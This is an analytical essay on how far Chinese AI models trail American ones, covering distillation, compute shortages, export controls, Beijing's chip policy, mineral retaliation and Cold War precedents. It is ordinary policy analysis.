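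### Benchmarks that flatter the follower

Differences in measurement probably explain part of the discrepancy. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch's four months gives eight, the same as CAISI's result. *The best Chinese LLMs offer* tentatively suggests that Chinese models may do worse on tasks unlike those they were trained on. Private tests can also overstate the gap, because testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, some of which may serve a degraded version.

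Chinese models are still useful, because a model can be good enough for most customers while being well behind on the hardest problems. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that hardly anyone did valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic so much money.

If Chinese labs are really nine or ten months behind, they are only about three months closer than their compute would predict, so there is much less for clever algorithms or distillation to explain.

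### Better algorithms

Chinese labs do get a lot out of little compute. By Epoch's estimates, Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-5. K2.5 came out in January 2026, less than six months after GPT-5, and scored only two points lower on Epoch's index. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six months of progress would cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.7, so a saving of almost sevenfold is still unexplained. (Epoch calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative. GPT-5 may also have used its compute inefficiently.)

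Moonshot's researchers might be better at finding algorithms. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) treats this as a real possibility. A lab short of compute has a strong reason to be efficient, and it can try risky ideas because it loses less when a run fails. DeepSeek invented a way for models to use less memory and a form of trial-and-error training that needs less compute, and other labs respect both. But labs use most of their compute for experiments, and richer labs can run more of them. Richer labs also pay better. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices. The biggest inventions, such as reasoning models that work through a problem before answering, came from OpenAI and Google.

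Copying is easier than inventing. After Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, a small academic team used limited public information to come close to reproducing it within seven months. Several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But Epoch AI points out that a copier still has to find out what works and then train a new model, which might take three months. American labs also read Chinese papers and can download Chinese models.

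Chinese labs copy algorithms, which explains why a sixteenfold shortage of computing power doesn't put them 21 months behind. But copying can't explain why the gap is shorter than the 12 months the formula predicts, because the column with g = 15 already assumes that they copy everything immediately. To be less than 12 months behind, they need something that helps a follower much more than a leader.

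### Distillation

The best candidate is distillation, because only a follower has a stronger model to learn from. Epoch AI gives an example from DeepSeek, which used answers from R1 to train smaller models made by Alibaba. The scores are in percent:

| Model | Active parameters | Competition mathematics (AIME) | Easier mathematics (MATH) | Science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
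| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

Parameters are the numbers a model adjusts during training, and active parameters are those it uses at each step. The smallest model keeps most of R1's skill at the easier mathematics but less than half of its science score. Distillation takes few resources to transfer a narrow skill but transfers a broad range of skills much less well, which fits V4's results on public and private tests.

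Epoch concludes that distillation can probably reduce the compute needed several-fold, but not tenfold. In the formula, a fourfold reduction corresponds to a gain of about six months, close to the Institute for Progress's estimate of six and a half. Both estimates rely partly on the experiments with R1, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they were independent. If Chinese labs are nine or ten months behind, the benefit may be closer to three months.

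People who train models disagree about how much distillation helps. A developer at the AI company Zyphra, who distils models himself, argues in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026) that the answers copied from another model mostly serve as a starting point. He says the big gains come later, from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and learns from its successes. He thinks Chinese labs distil because it is cheaper than hiring experts to write training data, but that they could hire the experts if they had to. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at Brookings, told the House committee on China that distillation can't fully account for Chinese progress, and pointed to the original research that Chinese labs publish. Moonshot denies that K3's improvement came from distillation and credits changes to the model's design, according to VOA's *US curbs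 on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

Moonshot has an obvious reason to deny it, just as Anthropic has a reason to name distillation, loopholes in the controls and talent as the only things that keep Chinese labs close. But the scale of the copying suggests that Chinese labs find it valuable. In February Anthropic reported that Chinese distillers had made 16 million exchanges with its models, most of them by the lab MiniMax. In September it reported 151 million exchanges in a single campaign by Alibaba, which targeted software engineering and other long tasks. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens (pieces of words) are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

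American labs are now trying to stop distillation. According to ChinaTalk, Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot suspicious patterns of questions. Anthropic says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. OpenAI says its own testers used to recover the hidden reasoning in 54 percent of attempts and now succeed in under 1 percent.

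These figures come from the companies, and they measure how much reasoning gets out, not how much worse Chinese models become as a result. Researchers have trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and other models improved greatly when trained on the reconstructions. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Coding is especially hard to protect because a model that edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer has to show the customer each action, and a Chinese lab can check the resulting code by running it. Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around its safeguards.

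Cyberattacks may be a partial exception. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor results there. If American models refuse most requests to write attacks, K3 would have had few good examples to copy. If so, a lab can keep followers from learning a skill by making its models refuse to show it, but ordinary customers lose access to that skill too.

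### Foreign chips and DeepSeek's attempt to do without them

Foreign chips don't explain why the gap is shorter than the formula predicts either, because the sixteenfold estimate already counts the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. But about two-thirds of China's compute comes from foreign chips, so losing all of them would triple R from 16 to 48 and add about five months to the gap the formula predicts.

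The real loss would probably be greater, because Chinese chips are harder to use for training than their speed suggests. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had been unable to complete a successful training run for R1's successor on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help from Huawei engineers. The company went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for running the model. Its next major generation, V4, appeared in April 2026, fifteen months after R1. Nobody outside the company knows how much of that time the failed attempt accounted for.

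A training run uses thousands of chips for weeks. The chips have to exchange results constantly, so one slow connection or software fault can hold up all of them. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Huawei's network for linking Ascend chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's, and that standard AI software supports it less well. The work of running a finished model is easier to split among small groups of chips. According to Global Times, the open-source project vLLM Ascend lists V4 Pro as supported on several Ascend configurations.

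DeepSeek's failure is weaker evidence now because Huawei's chips and software have improved since. Triolo told VOA that 2027 will be "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. A leading model trained entirely on Chinese chips would be much stronger evidence of independence than any benchmark score so far.

### Whether the gap will widen

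Many forecasts now expect Chinese models to fall further behind. According to Global Times, CNBC reported in late November that limits on Nvidia chips and on distillation could widen the gap through 2027. Tom's Hardware mentions a gap of up to nine months. Even Xiang Ligang, the analyst who expects Chinese lithography to catch up, said the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

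A nine-month gap is about what the formula predicts if China loses its rented chips, which provide roughly a third of the compute it can use for its most advanced training. Losing a third multiplies R by 1.5, which adds just under two months to a gap of seven. The title of ChinaTalk's November article on remote access put the value of that access at six months. A lab would have to lose about three-quarters of its compute for the formula to add six months. That could be true of some labs, since Triolo says Moonshot and Alibaba rely on foreign data centres more than others do.

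The delays may already have started. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters that the new rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it lost all its foreign compute. Longer intervals widen the average gap even if each new model is as close to American models at release as before. If every release matches an American model from six months earlier, a lab that releases every six months is nine months behind on average, and a lab that releases once a year is twelve months behind.

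Limits on distillation and compute should affect Chinese models at different times. Chan told VOA that losing distilled data would mainly slow the smaller updates between flagship models, because labs use such data in the later stages of training. Losing foreign compute would mainly slow the large initial training runs behind new flagships.

Chinese labs could keep up for a while by putting more of their compute into training their best models. Suppose an American lab has 160 units of compute and a Chinese lab has 10. If each uses a tenth on its best model, the American training run is sixteen times as large. If the Chinese lab uses half instead, the ratio drops to about three, a delay of only five months under the formula. But the Chinese lab then has only five units left for experiments and customers, while the American lab has 144. The Chinese lab can skip experiments only while it can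 copy other people's results. Epoch AI finds that MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs.

Serving customers may be less of a burden, because Chinese labs can use Chinese chips for it and some of their models are very cheap to run. At list prices, UK AISI would pay about $85 for one long simulated attack by Claude Opus 4.6, $46 for one by GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for one by V4 Pro. Prices can differ from costs, but a difference that large probably means that V4 Pro needs much less computing power for each answer.

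A shortage of computing power threatens smaller Chinese labs more than the large companies. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have other income and are thought to hold large stocks of Nvidia chips. Hindustan Times reports that DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai lose money and have to keep releasing models to attract investors. These smaller labs built most of the Chinese models closest to the frontier. They might still rent computing power through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan, or get some of the Nvidia H200 chips reportedly stored in Hong Kong if Beijing allows the chips into the mainland.

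Epoch AI wrote in April that the overall compute gap had probably not changed much, which would explain why the gap between models hadn't either. It thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, but was less sure about the longer term. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said earlier in 2026 that the gap might be widening. But in June, when Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long". His company was worth $7 billion when it went public in January and $65 billion by July, according to CAISI's (2026) assessment of GLM-5.2.

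### Whether a lead compounds

If R and g stay constant, the follower stays the same number of months behind. The lead grows if better AI lets the leader improve faster than the follower can.

AI that does AI research could widen the gap between models even if the compute gap stayed the same. A lab with sixteen times as much compute can run far more copies of a better model as researchers. Epoch AI thought in April that the benefit of using AI this way was "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", but expected this to change within a few years. The leader could also keep its best models to itself, which would leave followers without recent models to distil.

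Suppose AI doubles the pace of American research, so that algorithms improve ninefold a year instead of threefold, and the labs keep the new methods secret. American effective compute then grows 45-fold a year while Chinese effective compute still grows 15-fold. If the Americans start with a tenfold advantage, it becomes thirtyfold after one year and ninetyfold after two.

The usual measure of the gap, how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now, would miss this at first. For ten months after the Americans sped up, Chinese labs would still be passing levels that the Americans had reached before then, so the measured gap would stay at ten months. It would then grow by about three and a half months a year. The time Chinese labs will need to reach the current American level would show the change sooner, rising from ten months to fifteen within the first year. The steady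 gap up to now is therefore weak evidence against compounding.

If Chinese labs copied the new methods immediately, though, both sides would grow 45-fold a year and the gap would shrink to about seven months. The speed-up can therefore widen or narrow the gap, depending on whether the methods stay secret. So far, new methods have spread fairly quickly through papers, public models and researchers who change jobs. An American lab that automated its research would have more to hide, and fewer people might need to know its methods.

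Chinese labs can also automate their own research. AI research is mostly software work, and according to ChinaTalk, Chinese models are closest to American ones in coding. Chinese labs could also use American coding models through resellers. But the number of chips limits how much automation can help, because a thousand automated researchers can't test their ideas any faster if the chips for experiments are already busy. That limit would slow the leader's acceleration too, but Chinese labs would reach it sooner because they have fewer chips for experiments.

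Musk's prediction offers a rough test. If by early 2027 a Chinese model matches the Fable of June 2026, Chinese labs will have needed about eight months to catch up, and there will be little sign of compounding. If it takes until the end of 2027, the gap will have grown a great deal, though the loss of rented chips could explain part of that growth.

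## Whether Beijing would give up, and what it can do in return

A chip shortage can keep China from advanced AI for good only if Beijing eventually stops trying to end the shortage. So far American pressure has had the opposite effect, and the shortage has become one of Beijing's main reasons for spending more. But there is much stronger evidence that Beijing is committed to chips than to AI itself.

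### Twelve years of chip policy

In 2014 the Chinese government set out to lead the world in every major part of the chip industry by 2030, as Chan (2026) told the House committee on China. Since then it has put an estimated $150 billion of public money into the effort, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. That is nearly three times what Congress authorised in the CHIPS Act, the American chip subsidy law of 2022. Beijing aimed for Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of the country's chips by the end of 2025, but they supplied about 30 percent.

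Officials must have seen that failure coming, and responded with more money. The third phase of the main state chip fund, launched in May 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The state planning agency is also drafting plans for a national network of data centres that would cost about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years. At least 80 percent of the technology would have to be Chinese, according to The Decoder's *Beijing's $295 billion AI buildout would require 80 percent domestic chips*.

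The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China's legislature approved in March 2026, sets policy until 2030. In the translation by Euclera, the government wants better advanced manufacturing processes, faster development of chipmaking equipment and materials, high-performance processors and high-density memory. An earlier Communist Party proposal for the plan promised "extraordinary measures" to achieve breakthroughs in chips and several other fields, as Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)* translates it. The plan also has the country's total research spending growing by more than 7 percent a year, which would raise it by at least 40 percent in five years. (That is less ambitious than it sounds. Spending grew 9.1 percent in 2025, and the plan lists the figure as "anticipatory", whereas its targets for grain and carbon emissions are "binding".)

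Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang oversees chip policy, and his office relies heavily on Huawei. Triolo's *Innovation under Pressure* describes a network of roughly 2,000 companies around Huawei that is supposed to make it 70 percent self-sufficient by 2028. It also describes about thirty organisations working on advanced lithography. Under pressure from Beijing, SMIC gives most of its advanced capacity to Huawei's processors.

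The government also requires some companies to buy Chinese products. Late in 2025 officials instructed data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips already installed. It was unclear whether the order applied nationwide, according to Thubron's *China bans Nvidia, AMD, and Intel AI chips from state-funded data centers*. Companies building new fabs must show that at least half of their equipment comes from Chinese suppliers, according to The Decoder's *Despite Trump's approval, China slows Nvidia chip imports to protect domestic industry*. Such rules may matter more than the subsidies, because they give Chinese suppliers customers who would otherwise have bought better foreign products.

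### The chips waiting in Hong Kong

What a government turns down shows more about its priorities than its spending and plans do. In December 2025 President Trump offered China Nvidia's H200, which is better than any Chinese AI chip. Within weeks Chinese officials had told technology companies not to buy it unless necessary and customs agents not to let it in. By then the companies had ordered more than two million H200s, nearly three times what Nvidia had in stock, at around $27,000 each, according to Asia Financial's *China Puts Strict Curbs on Purchases of Nvidia's H200 Chips*.

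Beijing relented slightly in the summer and agreed to let selected companies buy limited numbers of H200s if they could explain why a Chinese chip wouldn't do. The first deliveries came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most of them had to stay outside the mainland. In November about 600,000 H200s were still held in Hong Kong, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Dealers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier and over $100,000 per chip, counting the rest of the server.

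The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong have more than half as much computing power as all the AI chips China will make in 2026. Chinese companies wanted them, but Beijing kept them out.

The refusal helps Huawei mainly in the long run, because the company already sells every AI chip it can make. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips have to write software for Huawei's, and investors in Chinese chipmakers can expect high prices and strong demand for years. Officials also considered requiring anyone who bought H200s to buy a set share of Chinese chips.

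The refusal was a smaller loss in time than in money. The Institute for Progress put China's total computing power at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October, so the chips in Hong Kong would have added about 13 percent. If each doubling of compute gains a lab about three months, 13 percent more would gain it two or three weeks. Even the full two million chips that companies ordered would have gained less than two months. So Beijing will give up a month or two of AI progress to protect its chipmakers, but that doesn't show it would give up two years.

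Beijing may also have been acting partly to gain leverage at first. Reva Goujon of Rhodium Group suggested in January that it was holding out "to see what bigger concessions they can get". But Beijing has kept most of the chips out through three meetings between Trump and Xi in 2026, and bargaining should have produced a deal by then.

Beijing's refusal was also easier to sustain while Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad. If America's November rule stops that, Beijing will have to choose between its chipmakers and its AI labs more often, and give up more each time. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, but those already in Hong Kong could easily be moved to the mainland. Beijing's decision to keep them there or let them in after the rule's grace period ends in February will show more about its priorities than its refusal so far.

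Beijing has not ended China's dependence on Nvidia either. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker Nvidia product that American rules allow, at a total list price of over $35 billion. If Beijing lets these cards in after refusing the H200, its policy would be hard to explain as a drive for independence alone.

### What Beijing wants AI for

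Chan told the committee in April that Chinese policymakers don't aim to build artificial general intelligence. He thinks they want a useful general technology that makes the rest of the economy more productive. The government's "AI Plus" programme, for example, aims to get AI into factories, hospitals, drug research, schools and public offices. He says Chinese policy and most of the Chinese industry focus on efficient models, wide adoption, and robots and other machines that use AI.

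The Five-Year Plan partly supports his view. Its list of new industries places embodied intelligence, meaning AI that controls a body such as a robot's, directly after chips. The entry covers training sites for robots, models to run them and the sale of humanoid robots. Local governments have already helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to record training data. AI News reports that the planners also want more phones, computers and robots with AI built in, and more use of AI in teaching, diagnosis and care for the elderly.

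The budget also supports Chan's argument. The data-centre network would cost about $59 billion a year, while large American technology companies planned to spend about $725 billion on AI in 2026. The comparison is a little unfair, because Chinese data centres are cheaper to build and the plan leaves out private spending. But Alibaba, one of the biggest private spenders, plans to spend only about $53 billion over three years. If Beijing believed that the first country to reach general AI would dominate the world, it would surely spend more than this, and it would have taken the H200 chips.

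Others consider the plan more ambitious. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that the government promises "extraordinary measures" to help make China a global leader in AI and quantum technology. Meicen Sun, a researcher quoted there, says that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers mainly wanted to avoid falling too far behind the United States. The Brussels think tank Bruegel interprets the plan as an attempt to make China the world's dominant technological power, which would require it to lead at the frontier as well as in applications.

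But governments use such language about many fields at once, and it commits them to little. Beijing's actions are better evidence against Chan. When it finally let in some H200s, it did so for training and told companies to run their models on Chinese chips. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) thought the purpose was to "temporarily ease the frontier training bottleneck". In February 2025, Xi included Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, in a rare meeting with private technology leaders. DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about building general AI, and nobody has reported that Beijing told them to stop.

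Chan himself says that Chinese labs pursue efficiency "largely out of necessity". A country short of chips and capital will concentrate on what it can do without them, whatever its preferences. Officials could also change their minds quickly if, for instance, an American lab automated most of its research and its models moved clearly ahead. Chan's account fits Beijing's current spending better than the alternatives, but it may not predict what Beijing would do after a shock.

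If he is right, the premise that Beijing will accept almost any sacrifice for advanced AI is wrong, or at least premature. The premise is closer to the truth for chips. Phones, cars, telecoms networks and weapons all need them, so Beijing would have strong reasons to make its own even if AI proved disappointing. Pressure is therefore very unlikely to persuade Beijing to abandon the chip industry its AI depends on. A government that mainly wants useful AI also loses less from being seven months behind, so holding it there gives Washington less bargaining power than many supporters of controls assume.

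### Waste, rivalry and scarce capital

A determined government can still spend badly. Triolo reports that the third phase of the chip fund has paid out slowly, because corruption scandals in earlier phases made officials cautious and Beijing paused to reorganise the fund's oversight. Ding's office was slow to issue instructions while ministries argued over who was in charge. The industry ministry, which oversees the fund, thinks Huawei has too much influence.

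Huawei's privileges also cause trouble inside the industry. Its affiliates recruit engineers from other Chinese companies, and it is building its own fabs, so two groups of companies, Huawei's and SMIC's, are learning to make the same kinds of chip with scarce engineers and some of the same scarce machines. The duplication could help if one group succeeds where the other gets stuck, but for now Huawei's fabs are well behind SMIC's.

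Local governments add to the waste by promoting favourites. In October 2025 a Shenzhen official released a video hinting that SiCarrier, the Huawei-linked toolmaker, had a major surprise planned for a trade fair. People in the industry hoped for news about EUV, but SiCarrier presented software for designing circuit boards.

Chinese AI start-ups can't raise nearly as much capital as their American rivals. Chan cites this, along with the export controls, as a reason they lack computing power. Lifting the controls alone would therefore not close the gap in compute, because the start-ups still couldn't afford as many chips.

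Fabs, on the other hand, seem to be short of machines more than money. SMIC ran its factories at over 93 percent of capacity in 2025, spent $8.1 billion on investment, and planned to spend about the same in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* (2026). A company with nearly full factories, a state shareholder and waiting customers would normally expand faster if it could buy the tools.

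This lengthens the delay and means estimates of Chinese progress based on announced budgets are probably too high, but it doesn't suggest that Beijing is losing interest.

### Whether American controls caused the drive

Triolo says the controls turned a half-hearted effort into a national priority, and Gregory Allen says Beijing had already decided on self-reliance years before. Both can find support in what happened before and after October 2022:

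| | Before October 2022 | Since October 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Official aims | Chinese companies to supply 70 percent of China's chips by 2025; China to lead in all major segments by 2030 | Breakthroughs in chips by "extraordinary measures" |
| Chinese toolmakers' share of sales in China | 10 to 15 percent | 25 percent in 2024, 35 percent in 2025 |
| What fabs bought | Mostly foreign tools, despite official pressure | More Chinese tools; at least half in new fabs |
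| What other buyers had to do | Officials urged them to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results | State-funded data centres to use Chinese AI chips; telecoms operators to remove foreign chips by 2027 |

(The figures for toolmakers come from CSIS. Bernstein's are lower, but they also show the share more than doubling.)

The official aims hardly changed, but Chinese companies, which had resisted buying inferior domestic products for decades, began buying more from domestic suppliers. Seven years of subsidies after 2014 had left Chinese toolmakers with a small share of their home market, but within three years of the controls that share had passed the 30 percent target Beijing set in 2015. Allen therefore seems to be right about the government, and Triolo about the fabs.

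The "before" column already includes some reaction to American pressure, which began before October 2022. Caixin Global (2025) dates the stronger push for self-reliance to the American restrictions that began in 2018, and Chan also counts the first Trump administration's measures against Huawei and over EUV as a turning point. But the toolmakers' share was still low in 2021, three years into that pressure, so the fear of losing foreign machines affected the fabs less than actually losing them did.

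Some of the change would have come without the controls. Chinese toolmakers had received state support for years and were getting better. China was also quickly building fabs for ordinary chips, which can be made with less precise machines, and CSIS thinks the toolmakers' gains probably came mostly from those fabs. The controls can get too much blame as well as too much credit. CSIS notes that China's chip output fell 9.8 percent in 2022 "following the imposition of export controls", but the controls arrived in October, so most of that fall must have had other causes.

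Comparing kinds of tool gives weak evidence that export controls have helped Chinese toolmakers. They have done best in etching and in depositing thin films, where they now have 40 percent of the Chinese market. Washington has barred the American companies that specialise in these tools from supplying China's advanced fabs. CXMT lost access to American tools in January 2025, and Triolo says it has since become a key testing ground for Chinese ones. Chinese toolmakers have done worst in lithography, where fabs could still buy ASML's older machines. This pattern is what we would expect if cutting off foreign tools creates demand for Chinese ones. But it would also appear if lithography is simply harder, so the comparison can't settle how much the controls contributed.

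American toolmakers' sales to China mostly kept rising, but companies told CSIS in 2025 that sales would have grown much faster if Chinese fabs hadn't been replacing American tools. Nobody can check that claim, and the companies have an interest in making it, but it is plausible that the replacements slowed growth to some degree.

The backfire claim is therefore probably true of chipmaking tools, but it is not true of AI so far. The evidence roughly fits Chan's view that the controls slowed Chinese AI in the near term and may speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Huawei still produces less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, so the extra Chinese chips are far from replacing the foreign ones China can't buy.

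Loosening the controls doesn't seem to reverse the effect either. An offer of H200s didn't reduce Beijing's support for domestic chips, as it should have if fear of being cut off were Beijing's only motive. Beijing may no longer trust American offers, but if so, selling it more chips won't restore that trust. The argument that controls help Chinese suppliers is stronger against controls that Washington has yet to impose. Chinese fabs still prefer ASML's immersion machines to domestic ones, so the MATCH Act could give Chinese lithography companies the demanding customers that earlier controls gave Chinese makers of etching tools.

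### Minerals, blacklists and investigations

China can make the controls expensive for the United States even if it can't get round them. It produces 99 percent of the world's newly refined gallium, about 80 percent of its natural graphite and 36 percent of its mined antimony, according to US Geological Survey estimates cited in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It is also the largest producer of germanium. Manufacturers use these materials in chips, satellites and military equipment.

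Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) describes how Beijing used this position in three steps. In December 2024, after the Biden administration expanded its chip controls, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, in response to Trump's tariffs, it put controls on seven rare earths. In October it went much further. Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025) explains that the new rule covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of the value, so $10 worth of material would bring a $10,000 device under Chinese control. Washington had long made a similar claim over foreign chips made with American technology.

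Trump threatened a 100 percent tariff and a ban on selling China critical software. Within weeks he and Xi agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea. China suspended the October rule for a year, and in exchange the United States shelved its rule on companies half owned by firms on the Entity List. China also agreed to drop competition and trade investigations of American chip companies, including Nvidia and Qualcomm, according to Hindustan Times' *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, US chip firm probes* (2025). This is the clearest case in which Chinese retaliation made Washington weaken an export control.

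Beijing can also punish companies for helping the United States. On 5 August 2026 it forbade anyone in China to deal with six American organisations that it accused of supporting sanctions over Xinjiang, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026). It did the same to an American testing company for helping the US communications regulator, and it tightened controls on drone parts the same day. It has also blacklisted TechInsights, which reported that TSMC had been making Huawei's designs through a third party.

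These organisations are small, and most can probably manage without China. ASML or Tokyo Electron would find that harder. If the MATCH Act obliges them to abandon Chinese fabs, Beijing could penalise them for complying, and they would have to choose which government's penalties to face. The threat may work best before the law takes effect, because it gives the Dutch and Japanese governments another reason to resist.

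### The truce and its January deadlines

The truce has rested on an unwritten understanding. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes it as Washington holding off on new technology restrictions while China allows exports of critical minerals. Neither side has kept to it very well. American officials complained that rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and on 16 November Washington issued the rule on rented computing power, days before Trump was due to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

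China's commerce ministry said the next day that it would take countermeasures if the United States persisted. It had an easy way to do so, since the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony was due to expire on 27 November. A week later it extended the suspension instead, though only for two months. Several important dates now fall close together:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
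| 10 January 2027 | The tariff truce and China's pause on its wider rare-earth controls expire |
| 27 January 2027 | China's pause on the gallium, germanium and antimony ban expires |
| About 17 February 2027 | The grace period for data centres that already rent chips to Chinese companies ends |

Beijing can therefore threaten Washington over minerals before the rule on rented chips takes full effect. It may be waiting to see how strictly the Commerce Department plans to enforce the rule. The two-month extension also avoided a quarrel while the two governments were negotiating a longer truce, and Xi was due to meet Trump again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

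China doesn't have to end the truce to cause shortages. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Voice of America that exporters still need licences and that the ban on sales to the American military remains in force. Chinese officials can slow exports by taking longer over each application, which is harder for Washington to respond to than an open ban.

But China's leverage has limits. Beijing had made clear for a year that it would regard new restrictions as a breach of the truce, and Washington imposed the November rule anyway. A full mineral ban would probably bring back high American tariffs. It would also lead more countries to build their own mines and refineries, much as American controls led Chinese fabs to buy Chinese tools. At a summit with India, Australia and Japan on 17 November, Trump was already promoting deals to reduce dependence on any single mineral supplier, according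 to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Refining gallium is much easier than building an EUV machine, so China may have less time to exploit its monopoly than the United States has had to exploit ASML's.

The MATCH Act could test the truce next. In a September article in The Korea Times, Triolo said that Chinese officials would see any new controls as a violation of the Busan agreement and would respond with wider restrictions on rare earths and the equipment for processing them. Trump can't promise Xi that Congress will show the same restraint he does, and it may pass the bill before the truce expires on 10 January. If it does, the allies would have at least 150 days to adopt the rules, and officials would still decide which machines ASML may service. Beijing could use those months to offer minerals in exchange for lenient enforcement.

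## Whether sabotage or an agreement could do what trade controls cannot

The two governments can trade minerals for servicing permits, but such a deal only changes how fast China builds chips. Trade controls limit what China can buy, and China can eventually make most of it at home. Some people conclude that China will stay below a given level of AI only if it decides to, either because Beijing thinks an agreement is worth keeping or because it faces a credible threat to sabotage any project that would exceed that level.

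They usually have superintelligence in mind, or AI that could automate the research leading to it. Few care whether China has models like those of 2026, and most would also stop the United States at the same point.

### Four precedents

From 1949 to 1994 the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used a committee called CoCom to keep lists of technology that they would not sell to the Soviet bloc. Many controlled items still got through. By the Soviets' own estimate, about 70 percent of the Western items they acquired in the late 1970s were under export controls, according to a report from the US National Academies. Soviet computing still fell far behind. In the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), the American lead ranges from three years for memory chips to more than ten for the best magnetic storage.

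The embargo probably explains only part of the Soviet lag. The CIA gave nine reasons for the lag, including central planning and secrecy between institutes, but not the embargo. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Lind and Mastanduno (2025) also argue that the Soviets fell behind mainly because their economy made poor use of the technology it did get. For instance, the Soviets bought a complete Japanese factory that could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first eighteen months because Soviet metals were too poor. Still, a former head of the Pentagon's export-control effort estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years, and ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that CoCom "worked". That is fair if the aim was to keep the Soviets behind, but the CIA thought they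 had enough computers for their most important military projects.

The Soviets could get by with a few good computers by reserving them for missiles. China would find that harder, because training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of chips. In most other ways, China is a harder target than the Soviet Union was. SMIC is five or six years behind TSMC, which is well within the CIA's estimated range for how far Soviet computing lagged. Yet Chinese AI models trail American ones by less than a year, so Chinese companies can clearly make good use of the chips they get.

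The second precedent is China's own atomic bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) describes how President Kennedy mused aloud about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities. His officials suggested joint action to Moscow, which refused. According to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001), the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options from diplomatic pressure to nuclear attack and found "no guarantee" that any of them would make China accept a ban on nuclear tests. In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department analyst, concluded that an attack would only "buy some time", perhaps four or five years. China would rebuild, probably underground and with better air defences. China tested its first bomb that October.

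American intelligence was also poor. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China's used uranium, so they had probably misjudged which plants mattered most. China had already lost its only foreign supplier, the Soviet Union, which began withdrawing its help in 1959, before it had delivered the key parts of a promised plutonium complex. China was one of the world's poorest countries, but it finished the bomb alone in five years. President Johnson decided to accept a nuclear-armed China, partly because America's much larger arsenal would still deter it. The United States might not be able to rely on deterrence if the first country to build superintelligence could disarm the others.

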